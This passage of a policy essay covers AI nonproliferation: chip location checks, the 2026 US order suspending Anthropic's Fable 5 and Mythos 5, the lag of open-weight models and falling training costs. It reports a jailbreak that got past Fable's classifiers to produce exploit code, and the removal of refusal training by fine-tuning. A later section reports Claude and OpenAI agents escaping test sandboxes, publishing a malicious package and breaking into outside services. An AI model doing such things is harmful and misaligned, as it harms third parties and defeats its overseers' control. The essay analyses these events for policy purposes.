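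Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as xAI's Colossus data centre had when it opened. The company also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company has not given a timetable or explained exactly how it will verify locations during government audits. The number of chips covered shows that many customers have installed the software, but not that it has caught or deterred any smugglers.

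Older chips are also a weakness. Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, but only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips have its cryptographic proof of identity. Nvidia could improve this through updates, but someone who has smuggled an H100 into China is unlikely to install them. Supporters of location checks can reply that old chips break and fall behind, so a state that wants to compete at the frontier has to keep buying new ones. That reply is much weaker for a small group, which could run a copied model on old chips for years.

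Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia without moving it, which is why BIS introduced its remote-access rule.

### What the checks would cost

The timing check itself is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the higher server estimate is $12.50 per chip a year, while a chip costs about $50,000 if an eight-chip server sells for $400,000. Tamper-resistant hardware would cost far more. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, and a flaw discovered after the chips ship might be impossible to fix.

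Investigators may be the scarcer resource. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. If it could follow up only ten alarms a month, receiving a thousand would help only by letting it choose the ten that looked worst.

### China and the fear of a hidden switch

In July 2025, less than three months after Cotton introduced his bill, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In Transformer's view, the bill contributed to China's suspicion. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, which allow a device to be turned off remotely. Its security chief, David Reber, wrote that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, only a vulnerability, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*.

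A timing check needs no kill switch and gives the checker no access to the chip's data. It reveals only that the chip is within a certain distance. But China's concern about future chips is reasonable, since American researchers openly discuss disabling chips that are in forbidden places. A buyer can read the code of Nvidia's monitoring program but must trust the company about much of what is inside the chip.

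In the rivalry that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a hidden switch would let Washington stop a Chinese AI project in seconds, without hacking a power plant or firing a missile. Beijing would have no similar way to stop American data centres. No government that expected such sabotage would knowingly build its most important project on chips that contained one.

Critics compare location verification to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that would have let the government read private communications. The comparison is unfair to timing checks, which only estimate where a chip is, but it is closer for licences that must be renewed to keep a chip running. If hospitals in Brazil came to depend on AI that ran on licensed chips, an American president could threaten to let the licences lapse during a trade dispute. A hacker who took over the licensing system could do the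 same damage. Governments could reduce the risk by requiring several parties to approve a shutdown, or by leaving out the shutdown mechanism, though a stolen chip would then keep working until someone found it.

Customers might also welcome location checks, which IAPS argues could reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted to be sure that servers with Nvidia chips would not "suddenly move to another ship", according to Fortune (2025). A Malaysian data centre that now has to apply for an American licence might prefer hourly location checks from Singapore if they actually exempted it from applying.

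### Chips from other makers

American location checks cannot cover chips that other countries design and make. If buyers see American chips as surveillance tools, some will switch to Huawei. Transformer's article describes Huawei as far behind in quality and scale, which limits how many buyers can switch for now. The Chinese government has its own reasons to want domestic chips, so dropping the checks would not necessarily bring Chinese customers back. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

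A slower chip may be good enough for North Korea or an armed group that only wants to run a copied model. If Huawei eventually makes enough chips to export them widely, American firmware won't keep them from such buyers, and only China could require Huawei's chips to report where they are.

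## Restricting access to a model: Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026

Chip controls do little against a group that already has a copy of a model. A developer can prevent copying by keeping the weights secure on its own servers. Everyone else then has to use the model through the developer's service, and the developer can refuse them access. In April 2026 Anthropic used this method to restrict a model that was very good at hacking. In June the US government went further and barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newer models unless the company obtained a licence.

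### Project Glasswing

The restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps people who want to repair them as well as people who want to exploit them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested it on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

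Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organisations it had selected, through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the company was adding about 150 organisations and the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That figure does not show how many of the flaws had been repaired.

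On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. Both used the same underlying model, so only the safeguards prevented ordinary customers from using Mythos 5's hacking capabilities.

Among the most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Suppose that one security request in 1,000 is malicious, and that the classifiers block 99 per cent of malicious requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Of a million requests, they would block 990 malicious ones and 49,950 harmless ones, or about 50 harmless requests for each malicious one.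 Such a model would be very frustrating for a security team that looks for flaws all day, which is a good reason to offer trusted defenders a version with fewer safeguards.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone.

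The order did not affect the company's other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). TNW's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, could still use Mythos Preview. The article somewhat conflates Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, but the companies kept access to the older Preview, which Lutnick had not named.

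Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. In a letter of 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), this let Anthropic release the model to more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5 stayed off. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, in a post that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes, and Fable 5 returned the next day. (German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates Mythos 5's partial return to 30 June, but Anthropic dates the government's approval to 26 June.)

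Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. They take effect immediately, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that this letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications.

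### A way around Fable's safeguards

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Fable had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the two sides' very different accounts of how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it could produce a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws that people already knew about.

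Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could also write the same exploit code. If these results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have switched to another model that day and done the same work.

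Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and its first public account was incomplete. On 12 June, when the government had given it only verbal evidence, Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It did not mention the exploit code until 30 June.

The tests also don't show what the next jailbreak might unlock. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable in thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the American and British governments. But Anthropic thinks someone will probably find one eventually, and it could give the public much of what the company had reserved for its partners. A cautious official might therefore treat even a harmless jailbreak as a warning. But if the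 government withdrew models on that basis, it would have to withdraw nearly every frontier model, because all of them can be jailbroken to some extent.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Officials had no agreed scale in June, so they could not easily explain why this jailbreak justified a shutdown and others did not.

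Officials may also have had other reasons. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. Kessler told Congress that the decision came from the government's own assessment of the risks, which it had not published. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked for the technical evidence. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether other models, including those anyone can download, had the same capability.

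### Is using a model an export?

US export law covers both sending a controlled item abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. But when a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on a server and only the answer crosses the border.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to the model counts as an export. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct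 the source code from it. The essay argues that if the possibility of reconstruction does not make access to object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model one.

BIS had also told companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

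Rozenshtein thinks the order's legal basis is plausible but depends on what the government was trying to control. A control on weights would fit the law best. It would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights, but it would shut out some of Anthropic's foreign researchers, who might be needed to fix the jailbreak. The government might instead treat dangerous answers, such as working exploit code, as controlled technology. That would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which was the fact in dispute.

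The order was also much broader than one of the rules Lutnick cited, which concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order applied equally to a Canadian hospital. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls. BIS addressed remote access again in November, in its rule on renting chips abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new authority.

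### Who chose the trusted users

Until 12 June, Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, mainly for the importance of the software they maintained. Between 26 and 30 June, it could give Mythos 5 only to organisations on the government's list. According to Anthropic, these were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). After he withdrew the controls, Anthropic still coordinated with the government on which other partners to give access.

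OpenAI went through a similar process without an order. It released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, to what Semafor calls a short list of government-approved partners. Mayer Brown quotes an announcement, evidently OpenAI's, of a release to a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". It is unclear from the announcement whether the government approved the partners or was only told who they were. OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request and called this a short-term step. According to Axios, it also complained that the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable.

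OpenAI restricted some uses of a single model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level in its own risk framework, for cyber capabilities. OpenAI gave selected organisations access on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI intends to widen access to those capabilities through Daybreak, a programme it runs itself.

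| Model | Who chose the trusted users | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Organisations that build or maintain critical software |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | Anthropic | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| Mythos 5, 26 June | Commerce Department, through an approved list | More than 100 US institutions |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, with the government informed or approving | A small group of "trusted partners" |
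| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities, September | OpenAI | A small group of testers |

By late 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to Anthropic's restricted capabilities through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is fairer than an invitation list because a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains an important program can apply, though Anthropic still decides who is approved.

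None of these methods tests directly for the rogue actors that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about. Lutnick's first order restricted access by nationality, which would exclude a British engineer repairing a power station's software and admit an American extremist. The lists restricted it by institution, which is more sensible because an institution has staff, premises and a reputation to lose. But an employee can still misuse an account, or a thief can take one over.

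Suppose each trusted organisation had a 0.5 per cent chance a year of letting an outsider use its account. The chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 22 per cent with 50 organisations and about 63 per cent with 200 (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Those odds would be alarming if each organisation held the weights, because a thief could keep a copy for ever. With Glasswing, the outsider would have access only until Anthropic noticed and closed the account.

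### Allies inside and outside the circle

European governments had little access even before the order. According to The Decoder, Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had negotiated access to Mythos 5 but lost it because of the order. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, after Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1.

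Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, but the Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations had access. TNW had not verified the report, and Anthropic had not explained the decision. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. One missed test may not amount to a policy, but it is a loss, because AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, according to Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI.

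American officials had some reason to be careful about foreign partners. Semafor reports that they worried Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern could justify checking the company, but hardly cutting off every Canadian and German. According to Tom's Hardware, politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands began to describe access to frontier AI as critical infrastructure that their countries needed more control over.

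The German Marshall Fund proposes that allies agree on common access standards and controls. It argues that existing export control bodies are too slow for AI because they have many members and decide by consensus. A smaller group could act faster, and its members have some leverage over Washington, which needs their help to control chips. But countries outside the group would have no more say than Europe had in June.

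### Accountable to whom?

Anthropic was clearly accountable to the US government, since it shut down two commercial products within hours of receiving a letter it disagreed with. It was much less accountable to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which could only wait.

The best argument for government control is that a company bears only part of the harm its model might do and earns money from keeping it on sale. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety, and the incentive to do so exists whether or not the accusation was fair. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, similarly argues that companies acting as gatekeepers know the technology better than governments do but also have to compete with one another. Governments may also have intelligence about attackers that companies lack, and voters can eventually replace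 their government.

Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with outside assessments and protection against favouritism. The June order had no published standard, and no one had described a formal appeal process. Commerce reportedly planned no similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking skills. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but a published standard applied to every company would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

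Kessler has since described the power as a threat held in reserve. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with the government on trusted partners. Asked what would happen if a company did not volunteer, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

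Like other threats, this one works only if those who comply can expect to be left alone. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before release and received the letter anyway. If other companies conclude that cooperation offers little protection, they will have less reason to cooperate. The administration would say that Anthropic brought the order on itself by refusing to fix the jailbreak.

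The shutdown also took a tool away from defenders. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied security experts called for an end to the restrictions. The direct loss was probably modest, because Mythos 5 had been out for only three days and some partners still had the Preview. The lasting damage may be to trust, because a hospital or a foreign power company will hesitate to build its defences around a model that Washington can switch off.

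Restricted access also concentrates power. The Glasswing launch partners included several of the world's richest companies, and the June list included US government agencies. These organisations can use the model to protect themselves, but an intelligence agency with the same access could also look for flaws in other countries' systems. China needs to deter the United States far more than terrorists. A rule that keeps Mythos from terrorists but gives it to US agencies may therefore look to China like preparation for an attack.

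Restriction does make attribution easier. By default, Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days, so it could check whether one of its customers had carried out an attack. But if someone used Mythos against a Chinese bank, the Chinese government could not read those records and would have to trust an American company, or the American government, to say who had done it.

### Break-ins by the developers' own agents

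The companies that restrict access to these models have not always controlled what the models do. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that staff had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, one of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

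TNW reports that in September Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. In August, AISI's testers caught agents from Anthropic and OpenAI taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lieu, says that OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July, also targeted a customer of another AI company and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services.

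A list of trusted users would not have prevented these break-ins, because nobody had stolen the weights and no customer was involved. Anthropic was entitled to run Mythos 5, and its staff presumably wanted the tests to stay closed. An accountable holder is still better than an anonymous one, because Anthropic told the public what had happened and its victims knew whom to blame. But accountability helps only after the damage is done, and in these cases it depended largely on the companies' willingness to investigate themselves.

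Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the June letter questioning Lutnick's order, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the bill to the OpenAI case. According to a CyberScoop opinion piece that opposes the idea, the bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order frontier AI companies to build in a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Lieu's support for the bill is consistent with his questioning of the order, since Congress could create a shutdown power and set rules for using it.

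Hackers could also target a kill switch, as they could the licensing system that some researchers propose for chips. The switch works only if somebody knows when to use it, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

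## Open-weight models and the falling cost of a given capability

Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within hours because the weights had never left its control. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because it does not know who has downloaded the weights, and the copies keep working even if the developer changes its mind, goes bankrupt or receives a letter from the US commerce secretary.

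An extremist group or small state might get a restricted capability without anyone publishing it, by stealing the weights or by training its own model on the restricted model's answers. It can also wait for the cost of training an equally capable model to fall.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers, add new safeguards and withdraw the model. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out, a developer that publishes the weights loses these options permanently.

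The main safeguard that remains when a model's weights are released is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can undo it with further training. This usually takes far less computing power than the original training, and someone had already done it to two of the models that Tech Against Terrorism tested.

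Some developers release models that do little to prevent misuse in the first place. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found that the model's safeguards were mixed and allowed it to help develop software exploits. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with exploits and offensive cyber operations without refusing.

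Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and know that no foreign government can switch it off. The Fable order showed why that last advantage matters. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's.

Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face is an AI company with skilled security staff, so its experience is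 probably a poor guide to how a hospital would manage.

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting access to a capability is most justified when the possible harm is severe, other measures work poorly, and the restriction can be aimed at the people likely to cause harm. Open release makes such targeting impossible, because a developer can refuse an account to a suspicious customer but can't stop that customer from downloading published weights. Keeping the weights private denies them to honest users too.

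### How far open models lag

The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from about three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day in the 2026 period, it took the best open model available and measured how long there had been a clearly better closed model.

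The estimated lag depends partly on what counts as catching up. Epoch treated an open model as level if the difference in scores could plausibly be statistical noise. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months.

Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months.

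AISI tested models only on hacking, using 70 short tasks that ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4-Pro.

AISI also ran both models on the simulated 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so the results do not show what either model could do against a well-protected company.

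AISI concluded from these tests that the leading open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI got similar results for GLM-5.2, judging its hacking skills to be about level with Opus 4.6 and its overall ability about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

The open models were also much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at advertised prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for every one with Opus 4.5, and the extra attempts might make up for some difference in skill.

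Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a reason why Chinese developers seem so close to American ones. American companies often take months to release a finished model, and their Chinese rivals use that time to keep improving their own. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have much better internal models than a comparison of released ones suggests. That is reassuring about the race between the companies, but the important date for defenders is when they can use a model themselves, because a power company gains nothing from one that only Anthropic's staff can try.

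### Waiting for an open Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, an open model with similar hacking skills would have been due between August and November.

AISI warned against assuming this, because the lag it reported describes how open models caught up with the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3's release date as 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. The Decoder reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, which supports AISI's warning.

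In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known security flaws, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on a test of turning flaws into exploits, which is closer to what an attacker needs. Fable's classifiers, which block many security requests, might explain part of GLM-5.3's lead over Fable on the first test.

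By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed GLM-5.3 as the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Counted back from August, that lag puts it level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. So there was probably no open equivalent of Mythos by mid-October, but it would be unwise to plan on another year before one appears.

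Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and first gave access to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. The delay of about two months at most gave the partners some time to prepare, but safety work on the model itself will have achieved less if users can undo it.

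### Frontier targets and fixed capabilities

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that advanced AI could make catastrophic terrorist attacks much easier, that some groups would attempt them, and that society is not ready to stop every attempt. She disagrees that the answer is to indefinitely keep such AI from spreading.

Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the best models at any given time. Training them takes more chips every year, so governments can keep track of the few companies able to do it. A fixed-capability target is a particular skill, such as helping a novice to attack the US power grid. Developers soon learn to reproduce such a skill for much less money, however expensive it was at first.

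Toner thinks a given AI capability needs less computing power every year, and that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to what would happen to nuclear controls if bombs needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

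Epoch has since estimated the delay at a year or less by comparing models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip with earlier frontier models. The estimate dates from August 2025 and is based on general benchmarks. A small model may match an older frontier model on exam questions and still be worse at carrying out a long cyberattack.

### How quickly the cost might fall

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today. The table gives the cost of reproducing it if that cost falls threefold or sixfold a year.

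| Years from now | Threefold fall a year | Sixfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $0.5 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $77,000 |
| 5 | $0.4 million | $13,000 |

The slower rate is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a fall of a little under threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues used a wider range of tests and got higher estimates, though still broadly consistent with earlier work. Sixfold is a reasonable figure for the faster case.

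Both rates are very uncertain. The 2024 study gave a 95 per cent range of five to 14 months for each halving, which would put the cost after five years anywhere from about $24,000 to $5 million. The estimates also describe average performance on benchmarks, and the cost of a particular skill, such as planning a biological attack, might fall more slowly or more quickly. Some of the savings may come only with very large training runs, which would make them less useful to a small group. The table also leaves out any fall in the price of chips, which would reduce the cost further.

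Even the slower rate would soon make a control with a fixed threshold ineffective. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, a $100 million training run uses 50 million chip-hours. A foreign data centre can rent 757 H100s to a Chinese company without exceeding the limit in the November 2026 rule, and the run would take seven and a half years on those chips. If the cost fell threefold each year, training a model of the same capability on them would take 11 days after five years. The Commerce Department could lower the threshold as costs fell, but it would then have to check more and more ordinary customers, as Toner predicts.

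These are the costs of training a model from scratch, which few extremist groups would try. If any developer publishes an equally capable model, everyone else need only download it and pay for the machines to run it. As long as companies keep publishing their best models, the lag of open models is therefore a better guide than the table to when small groups will get a capability. If all companies stopped publishing them, the table would show roughly how much longer small groups would have to wait.

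### What to do with the time

Toner calls the gap between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. In that time, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping power and water companies improve their security, putting the newest AI into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, her suggestions include screening orders for dangerous materials, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as sketches, since she is not a specialist in either field.

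Toner wants to lower s, the chance that an attack succeeds, in the deterrence condition p × C > s × G. Unlike restricting the capability, this does not shorten the list of suspects, so the attacks that do succeed will be no easier to trace.

Toner supports some restrictions. She approves of keeping new models private for months or years before equivalents become openly available, because this lengthens the buffer. She thinks chip controls could realistically limit how many organisations can train frontier models, but could not stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. Her argument does not cover the danger that an AI system escapes human control. She is much less confident that society could adapt to that.

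She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous AI indefinitely. This seems a little unfair, because they too say that nonproliferation only buys time. The disagreement is about whether defenders can use that time well enough. Hendrycks and colleagues describe biological attacks and attacks on infrastructure as offence-dominant, meaning that attacking is easier than defending. A virus can spread round the world before anyone makes a vaccine. A power company may depend on decades-old control software that it cannot switch off to update.

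If they are right, a short buffer will not do much good. Suppose defenders repair 15 per cent of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After four months 52 per cent are still vulnerable, and after seven months 32 per cent. If developers delayed open release by another six months, the figure would fall to 12 per cent, but an attacker who wants to black out a city may need only one of the remaining systems.

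Publishing a fix for a software flaw can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers with a model like GLM-5.3 can work from every fix that Project Glasswing's partners publish until users install it, so finding flaws faster is of limited use unless users also update faster.

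Another reply to Toner is that defenders will always have the newest models, which should beat the older ones attackers use. She thinks this will partly work in some cases. It is most plausible for software that updates automatically, and least plausible for a water company with no security staff, or for a disease, where defenders could know how to make a vaccine without having a hundred million doses.

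Offence-dominance is a good reason to want a longer delay, but the delay would still be temporary, because training costs fall whether or not the capability favours attackers. For biological weapons, the most durable controls may be on physical things. Better software will not reduce the need for a pathogen, laboratory equipment and somewhere to work, and screening DNA orders remains useful however cheap the models become. Toner admits that her approach may fail if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years. Hendrycks and colleagues' approach would face the same problem, because its restrictions would also have less time to take effect.

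### Stolen weights

Model weights are an attractive target because stealing one file can give a thief what the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) introduced the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that Hendrycks and colleagues use. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states.

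RAND assumes that a developer at SL3, the security level meant to protect against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, faces roughly ten experienced professionals who work for several months with up to $1 million. At SL5, it faces about a thousand people with years of preparation and up to $1 billion.

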